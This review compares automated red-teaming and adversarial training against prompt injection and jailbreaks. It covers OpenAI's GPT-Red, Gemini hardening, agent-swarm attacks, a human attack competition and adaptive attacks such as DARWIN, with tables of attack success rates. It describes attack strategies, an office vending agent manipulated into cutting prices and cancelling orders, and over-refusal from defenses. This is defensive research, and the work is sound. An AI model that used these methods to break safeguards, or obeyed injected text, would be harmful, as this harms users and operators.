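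A smaller experiment supports using an attacker that keeps learning. OpenAI trained a small GPT-5-series defender against three opponents: a frozen model, a frozen model that could query the defender, and an attacker trained through self-play. The self-play attacker produced the fastest improvement and the most robust defender on unfamiliar direct injections, where the hostile text comes from the user. But the experiment didn't include the method used for GPT-5.6, which learned from attacks by an attacker that had already finished training, so it is unclear whether training the two together would have made GPT-5.6 more robust.

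The loop repeats roughly once per release. OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong attackers over six months and used them on each new production model. This practice began with GPT-5.2 according to the paper, but with GPT-5.3 according to the *GPT-Red* announcement.

### What GPT-5.6's scores measure

According to the announcement, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from a public competition and differed from those the attacker trained on. The paper gives the same comparison in average attack success rates, so 13% may not be the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. Part of the attacker's advantage comes from querying the defender. GPT-5.5 without special training roughly matched the human red-teamers when it made a single attack, and did considerably better when it could test drafts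 on the defender.

The results for GPT-5.6 vary widely with the test.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | GPT-Red, averaged over all its attempts | 0.05% |
| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | A class found by an early GPT-Red | 4.1%, down from 94.8% for GPT-5.1 |
| Competition scenarios | New attacks by GPT-Red, with queries to the defender | Below 4% |
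| Competition scenarios | Saved attacks written by people | 0% |
| Indirect injections kept out of training | Previously successful attacks, including whole datasets and one domain | 11% to just under 50% |

The last row shows the weakest result, partly because OpenAI selected attacks that had worked before. For one part of this test, it trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. Ambiguous cases and grading errors also prevent any model from getting a perfect score. Even so, the gap between the first and last rows shows that a single robustness figure is not very informative.

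The below-4% result is more informative than the score on saved human attacks because GPT-Red could revise its attempts. The test also excluded safeguards outside the model, which would make an attack harder. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's injections, while GPT-Red had not trained against GPT-5.6. CoER's test has a similar weakness. A stricter test would let GPT-Red continue training against the finished model, or train an unrelated attacker.

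OpenAI reports that the hardening didn't reduce GPT-5.6's general abilities or cause over-refusal. It also acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks for prohibited content than on other injections. The large gains are therefore stronger evidence of protection for agents reading hostile text than of protection against the jailbreaks most academic systems study.

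GPT-Red has also attacked a working product, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order another item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result. The company keeps GPT-Red private.

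### Google's rounds of attack and repair

Google began publishing details of its loop earlier. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that run continuously against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains one of its automated methods, Actor Critic, in which a model proposes an injection and the target system returns a probability score. The attacker doesn't know the user's conversation in advance, so the injection has to work across many possible conversations.

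Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tunes Gemini on prompt injections found by automated red teaming, to teach it to ignore them and continue with the user's task. This is repeated hardening, because the search for attacks and the training of Gemini are separate steps.

In an email scenario, one adaptive attack succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, SecurityWeek reports. Adapting attacks to the defenses being tested raised the attacks' success rate in 16 of 24 cases, so testing only with fixed attacks would have overstated how well many defenses worked.

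For the version of Gemini in its office applications, Google also looks for attacks through human red teaming, rewards for outside researchers and public reports. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how the company expands newly found attacks into synthetic examples, which help retrain the classifiers that screen content. Google also hardens Gemini itself. Fixed rules limit which tools the agent can use in sequence. Google also removes suspicious links, asks users to confirm some actions and notifies them when it has blocked an attack. If an injection works on the model, one of these layers may still prevent the harm.

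The later safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise covers training, safeguards during use, monitoring after launch and action against abusive accounts. Its jailbreak tests focus on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological harm.

### Trained attackers as tests at Anthropic, and a contrast from xAI

A company can also use a trained attacker only to evaluate its model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, mention that Anthropic has used Shade, a learned attacker from the security company Gray Swan, this way. The *GPT-Red* paper cites Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of rewarding a model for resisting attacks from people, prompted models or real use. Neither paper describes Anthropic training an attacker and Claude together.

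xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports an ASR of 0.33 on AgentDojo, apparently meaning that a third of the attacks succeeded. The figure stands out because AgentDojo is an older benchmark whose standard attacks had stopped working on many leading models by then. It comes from a single version of Grok, so it doesn't show whether xAI's training had improved resistance.

### The public competition

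Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 models from several companies against human attackers instead of automated ones. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to cause a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The models had anonymous names, so participants didn't know which one they were attacking.

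Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with ASR ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate was high partly because 16.2% of attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through screenshots, but its rate on ordinary tool tasks was also high, at 8.9%. Google had improved this generation's resistance through automated red teaming. That training may well have helped, but it clearly did not make the model robust to everything people would try.

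The low percentages also understate what a persistent attacker can do, because they count every attempt, including early drafts. People broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), even though only one attempt in 200 worked. The number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Participants had some advantages over ordinary criminals, since they could see the conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to cause. Most of the models also had their reasoning mode switched off. But each attack had to succeed within a single turn, so participants couldn't manipulate an agent gradually over several turns.

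Attacks that broke the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, were especially likely to work on other models. The 44 saved attacks of this kind succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, while none of the saved attacks on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. This supports OpenAI's decision to train its attacker against its most robust models, since an attacker trained against weaker models can learn tricks that don't work on stronger ones.

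Gemini 3 Pro was tested only with saved attacks, and 16% of them succeeded, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this gap arises because people had chosen some of the saved attacks for working on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Attacks by groups of agents

By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of saved attacks from the competition worked on recent Gemini models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether these models could also resist attackers that cooperate and adapt. They work at Google DeepMind, so in testing Gemini they were testing their own company's models.

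Their system runs eight teams of two agents. The agents share notes, look at each other's best attempts and draw on a collection of strategies that worked earlier. Each agent can test 20 injections, for a total of 320 per scenario. An attack succeeds if the defender's next turn includes a specified tool call with almost exactly the right parameters. For example, while a user is booking a tutor, the injection might make the defender record a set of vital signs.

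The table shows the number of scenarios, out of 100, in which at least one attack succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker throughout and couldn't see the defender's reasoning.

| Defender | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97 | 99 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 99 |
| GLM-5.3 | 99 | 99 |
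| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon was far more resistant than the other models, but even it failed in a third of the scenarios. Its results depended heavily on the attacker. In the main comparison, it resisted each of the three Flash models in all 100 scenarios for 150 attempts, so a company that tested it only with these attackers would have found no failures.

Gemini 3.8 Flash broke Gemini 4 Argon in 0 scenarios when it couldn't see the defender's reasoning and in 8 when it could, which supports OpenAI's decision to give its attacker this access. Learning from earlier scenarios helped even more. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, it succeeded in 65 scenarios when its strategy collection stayed empty and in 95 when it could add strategies along the way. The attacker's weights did not change in either case, so an attacker can adapt substantially without further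 training.

These rates don't translate directly into real harm. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defenses outside the Gemini models. They also chose harmless goals, so that a model couldn't resist an attack merely by recognising a dangerous action. In a separate test with Gemini 3.6 Flash's defenses on, a weaker version of the attack succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries. The attacker, goals and number of attempts also differed, so this result can't show how much the outside defenses helped. The main study didn't include GPT-5.6 or Claude, so it can't be used to rank the companies' methods.

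### What the companies concede

Neither OpenAI nor Google presents its loop as a permanent solution. OpenAI wrote in its Atlas post that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and the GPT-Red paper still describes robustness as far from solved. Gavish likewise says Google can't fix the problem once and move on. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that hardening the model probably isn't enough and recommend several layers of defense.

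Some outside experts consider the risk inherent in this kind of agent and call it "a feature not a bug" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Rami McCarthy, a researcher at the security company Wiz, says that reinforcement learning is a way to keep adapting to attackers but isn't enough on its own, according to BusinessGhana.

Outside testing also finds weaknesses that a trained attacker may miss. The UK AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports during one collaboration. OpenAI responded by changing its products, enforcing its policies more strictly and training its classifiers further.

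Users must manage part of the remaining risk themselves. According to Fortune (2025), Atlas launched with a logged-out mode that denies the agent access to the user's accounts, and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users in control on sensitive sites. OpenAI also advises users to give the agent narrow instructions and to check each confirmation request before the agent sends an email or completes a purchase.

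## Tests by attackers the defender never trained against

A co-trained defender usually does well against its own training partner, but people who want to misuse the model will try other attacks and adjust them based on how it responds. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a defense should be tested against the attacker that computer security assumes, one who knows how the defense works, designs the attack around it and has plenty of computing power. They don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of processors can break it in a day. Tests are finite, so evaluators should also report the attacker's budget, such as the number of queries allowed.

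The automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the most promising prompts to write the next batch. For some defenses, GRPO trains the attacker between sessions of five attempts. For others, a language model rewrites earlier prompts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defenses in a competition.

The team tested 12 published defenses, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Circuit breakers, which had worked well on Llama in Liu and colleagues' tests, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo's standard injections, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. In 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every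 time, while the search succeeded in 69%.

Attackers succeed more often when they have a description of the defense. The defense MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless summarizing task in place of the user's request. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to an injection. The search beat MELON 76% of the time with no information about how it worked, and 95% of the time with a full description.

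The attacker's resources also affect the success rate. *Learning to Inject* reached only 21.9% against Meta SecAlign, using an attacker with 1.5 billion parameters and 260 queries per case. Nasr and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro, allowed up to 800 queries and let the attacker see the defender's full output. The two teams also used different selections of AgentDojo cases, but the gap between their success rates is large enough to show that such a rate means little without a description of the attacker.

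Nasr and colleagues' argument partly supports co-training. They write that in research on image classifiers, training on fixed or weak attacks failed, and only training that optimized attacks against the model as it learned gave meaningful robustness. That robustness covered only the kinds of attack used in training. One of the 12 defenses, Data Sentinel, had trained its detector to withstand attacks optimized against it, but the new attacks still bypassed it in every case. None of the 12 was co-trained with an attacker model that learned by reinforcement learning, so these results don't show how MAGIC or similar systems would do.

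### DARWIN against MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment

*DARWIN* tests this more directly by running its attack against three defenders released by the MAGIC team and one from *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025).

Lifelong Safety Alignment starts from a model hardened with circuit breakers. GPT-4o extracts strategies from ten jailbreak papers, and a 32-billion-parameter attacker applies them to 4,000 harmful requests, revising the attempts that fail. The attacker then trains on its successful attacks, much as in MART. Next, the defender learns to refuse those attacks, with ordinary conversations mixed in to keep it useful. The cycle runs twice.

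With eight tries per request, the trained attacker broke the original model on 73% of 100 new requests. The final attacker broke the final defender on only 7%. An existing adaptive attack that had no part in the training was more successful, breaking the original model every time and the final defender 38% of the time. This was an early sign that other attackers would break the defender more often than the 7% figure suggested. Wang and colleagues included XSTest in the defender's training data, so XSTest is no longer a fair measure of its over-refusal.

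DARWIN's attacker keeps a written pool of strategies instead of training a model's weights. The pool grew from 50 to 200 strategies. New ones come from public sources, from combining or altering old ones, and from revising ones that failed. To enter the pool, a strategy must differ enough from the others and succeed at least 80% of the time against the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B.

During an attack, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model uses one strategy to disguise the request. If that fails, it applies another on top, then a third, before starting again. It can try 20 such chains, for a total of 60 queries. The program also records which strategies work well after which others:

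new preference = old preference + 0.1 × (reward + 0.5 × best preference for the following step − old preference)

The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With 200 strategies, each strategy's preference starts at 1 ÷ 200 = 0.005. One success raises a strategy's preference to 0.005 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.0025 − 0.005) ≈ 0.105. After the program rescales the preferences to add up to 1, the chance of choosing that strategy next has risen from 0.5% to 9.5%. The preferences carry over to later requests, so the attacker gradually adapts to the particular defender.

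GPT-4o scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The last column of the table gives successes divided by queries, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Defender | Attack success rate | Average queries per request | Successes per 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 2.8 | 36 |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 6.3 | 16 |
| MAGIC, Llama 3.1-8B | 97% | 12.5 | 8 |
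| Lifelong Safety Alignment | 92% | 20.6 | 4 |

The first result is the least surprising, because every strategy in the pool had already worked on the model that defender was trained from. The Llama defender didn't have this disadvantage, and the attack still broke it on 97% of requests. DARWIN doesn't report the same test on the models before their safety training, so it is unclear how much that training slowed the attack. The attacker also had no special knowledge of how the defenders were trained, so this test is easier for the defenders than the one Nasr and colleagues recommend.

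### More tries or a better attack?

A defender can do well on a benchmark and badly here because most benchmarks give each attack one try. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^20 = 64% after 20 tries and 95% after 60, even if the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries.

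The formula assumes that every request is equally vulnerable. But a 5% success rate could also mean that attacks always succeed on 5% of requests and never on the rest, in which case 20 tries per request would still break only 5% of them. Real defenders fall between these two extremes.

In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much attackers gain from repetition alone. They attacked Qwen2.5-7B with 100 harmful requests, first without protection and then with extra instructions and a check on its answers. One attacker could read the model's replies and revise its prompts, while another learned only that each attempt had failed. The table shows how many requests succeeded for each attacker.

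| Setup | One fixed prompt | Ten tries, replies hidden | Ten tries, replies visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 33 | 70 | 72 |
| Layered defense | 11 | 41 | 48 |

Most of the increase came from trying again, and reading the replies made no statistically significant difference. The formula predicts that ten independent tries with an 11% chance each would break 69 requests, but the attacker that couldn't read the replies broke only 41, evidently because some requests were much harder than others. Similarly, Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries.

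DARWIN succeeded on 92% of requests against Lifelong Safety Alignment with sixty tries per request, while that system's own attacker succeeded on 7% with eight. By the same arithmetic, repeating the latter attack independently for sixty tries would succeed on 1 − 0.93^(60/8) = 42% of requests, or fewer if some are harder than others. The two tests used different requests and judges, but more tries alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

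MAGIC's 14-billion-parameter defender also seems to have faced a better attack. In Wen and colleagues' tests, 7.6% of WildJailbreak prompts and 0.9% of WildGuardTest attacks succeeded in a single try. DARWIN succeeded in 16% of its queries, even though hard requests take more queries, which lowers that figure. The evidence is less clear for the Llama defender. DARWIN succeeded in 8% of its queries, while 14.7% of WildJailbreak prompts had worked in one try, so repeated tries could explain much of the defender's failure against DARWIN.

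Comparing attacks with the same budget avoids this problem. With 60 queries per HarmBench request, TAP broke Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1.5% of requests, MAGIC's attacker broke it on 36.2%, and DARWIN broke it on 78.2%. Having many strategies wasn't enough, since an attacker that chose at random from 200 strategies found online reached only 25.2%.

Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as successes, an attacker with 60 tries would appear to break 45% of requests without obtaining anything harmful. For the main tests on commercial models and filters, DARWIN rescored the saved results with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the success rates hardly changed. It reports no such check for the MAGIC and Lifelong Safety Alignment defenders.

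### What a lower success rate is worth

Even a defender that eventually fails can make attacks take more tries. Halving the chance that each try succeeds from 5% to 2.5% lowers the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries from 64% to 40%. This helps most when a company runs the model, since the company can limit queries or suspend accounts after several suspicious ones. It helps less with open weights, because an attacker can run the model privately as many times as their hardware allows.

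A successful jailbreak also doesn't always produce a very useful answer. DARWIN graded answers from 0 to 1 on how specific and convincing they were, with 0 for a refusal. GPT-5.5 complied with 93.7% of HarmBench requests, but the average score across all requests was 0.53, so the successful answers averaged at most 0.57. The paper doesn't report these scores for MAGIC or Lifelong Safety Alignment.

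The co-trained defenders in DARWIN's tests are fairly small, with the MAGIC models ranging from 7 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger models may learn more from the same training. But size alone can't explain the failures, because the attack also succeeded against GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on most requests.

Changing a model's weights can sometimes protect it against a newly trained attacker. In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) trained five reasoning models without co-training. They paired plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions. Both versions end with the same few chat-format tokens, just before the model's answer. Training makes the model's activations at those tokens in the jailbreak version match the original model's activations for the plain request. The model therefore begins answering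 the jailbreak in nearly the same state as it would the plain request, which it would usually refuse.

Shah and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each finished model. These attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the original models, but almost never against three of the five hardened ones. This is encouraging, and it took only about 100 jailbreak pairs per model. But some of the attackers may have succeeded too rarely at first for GRPO to improve them. Continuing to train an attacker that already breaks a similar model would be a harder test. The study also measured the jailbreak defenders' usefulness mainly with a knowledge exam, which wouldn't show whether they refuse harmless requests.

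The method worked less well against prompt injection, and no defense the team trained on Gemma-4-E4B held up. For GPT-OSS-20B, the ranking of defenses depended on whether the attacks were fixed or came from newly trained attackers. Training on activations let through 29.6% of the fixed injections in one benchmark, compared with 4.4% for a method that trained the model's written output. Against newly trained attackers, the activation method did better, letting through 37.0% compared with 57.4%.

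### Defenses outside the model

Developers can train a separate filter against the attacker instead of changing the defender's weights. This leaves the main model's abilities intact, and the same filter can protect several models. But anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out, whereas they would have to remove or bypass safety trained into the weights.

DARWIN's own filter starts from Qwen3Guard and learns over 20 rounds from disguised prompts that the attacker writes against the filter's latest version. Nine-tenths of the training examples are harmless, to limit over-refusal. The filter allowed 80% of a difficult set of harmless prompts, but only 59% when its training left out disguised harmless prompts.

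The filter also improved against attack families excluded from its training. Their success rate fell from 54% at an early stage to 26% at the end, compared with 49% when the training attacker kept its original 50 strategies. These test attacks were fixed, so the results don't show what would happen if an attacker adapted their methods to the finished filter. When DARWIN tested attackers and filters from different stages, later attackers often beat earlier filters. For example, an attacker with 150 strategies succeeded 84% of the time against the filter from the 50-strategy stage.

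Most of the filter's benefit didn't require the attacker to keep evolving. The finished filter caught an average of 95.0% of harmful prompts across nine fixed benchmarks. A filter trained against a frozen attacker with all 200 strategies caught 92.5%, and one trained on a fixed set of that attacker's prompts caught 89.6%.

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses a guard that rewrites suspicious requests as a summary of the task, a list of the risks and advice on how to respond. The main model receives this rewrite instead of the original prompt. Another model scores the answer, and the guard tries again if the answer seems unsafe. The guard learns by comparing rewrites that led to safer and less safe answers.

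The next table uses results from each paper's full adaptive test to compare EvoDefense with the layered defense that Bayoumi and colleagues tested. The attack success rates are for HarmBench requests.

| Defense | Protected model | Attacker's budget | Without defense | With defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoDefense | Qwen-7B | 20 rounds | 30.5% | 6.3% |
| EvoDefense | Mistral-7B | 20 rounds | 45.3% | 11.3% |
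| Layered defense | Qwen2.5-7B | 10 tries | 74.3% | 45.0% |
| Layered defense | Llama 3.1-8B | 10 tries | 47.7% | 11.7% |

EvoDefense also roughly doubled the average number of rounds an attack took on Qwen and raised it from 6.1 to 15.3 on Mistral. But this test used AutoDAN-turbo, which had also supplied some of the guard's training prompts, so the low attack success rates don't show how well the guard handles an unfamiliar attacker. They also don't show that filters work better than hardened weights, because the papers use different models and attacks.

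The layered defense needs no training. It marks the user's message as data, adds a safety reminder and has the model check its own answer in a fresh context. The final check provided most of the advantage over a single added instruction, because the fresh context doesn't contain the attacker's prompt. The check depends on the model recognizing its own harmful answers, which may explain why Qwen remained much more vulnerable than Llama. The full defense increased refusals of harmless XSTest questions from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama.

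Layering defenses helps less if they fail on the same requests. Two defenses that each fail 20% of the time would both fail on 4% of requests if their failures were independent, but on 20% if they always failed together. On Qwen, Bayoumi and colleagues' attacker broke the safety reminder on 60% of all requests, but on 73% of the requests where it also broke the data markings. The two defenses therefore failed together more often than chance would predict.

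Nasr and colleagues tested a filter protecting a model that had also had safety training. Their version of Meta SecAlign is built on Llama 3.3 70B, and PIGuard is a filter designed to detect prompt injections. The median number of queries includes only successful attacks.

| Setup | Adaptive attack success rate | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 14 | 57% |
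| Meta SecAlign | 96% | 37 | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B with PIGuard | 61% | 45 | 31% |
| Meta SecAlign with PIGuard | 64% | 93 | 38% |

Combining Meta SecAlign with the filter made successful attacks take more than six times as many queries as on the unprotected model. The combination didn't stop more attacks than the filter alone, and the filter roughly halved the number of tasks that either model completed. Meta SecAlign was trained on attacks prepared in advance, so a co-trained model might add more protection when combined with a filter. None of these papers tests a co-trained model and a filter together against an attacker that adapts to both.
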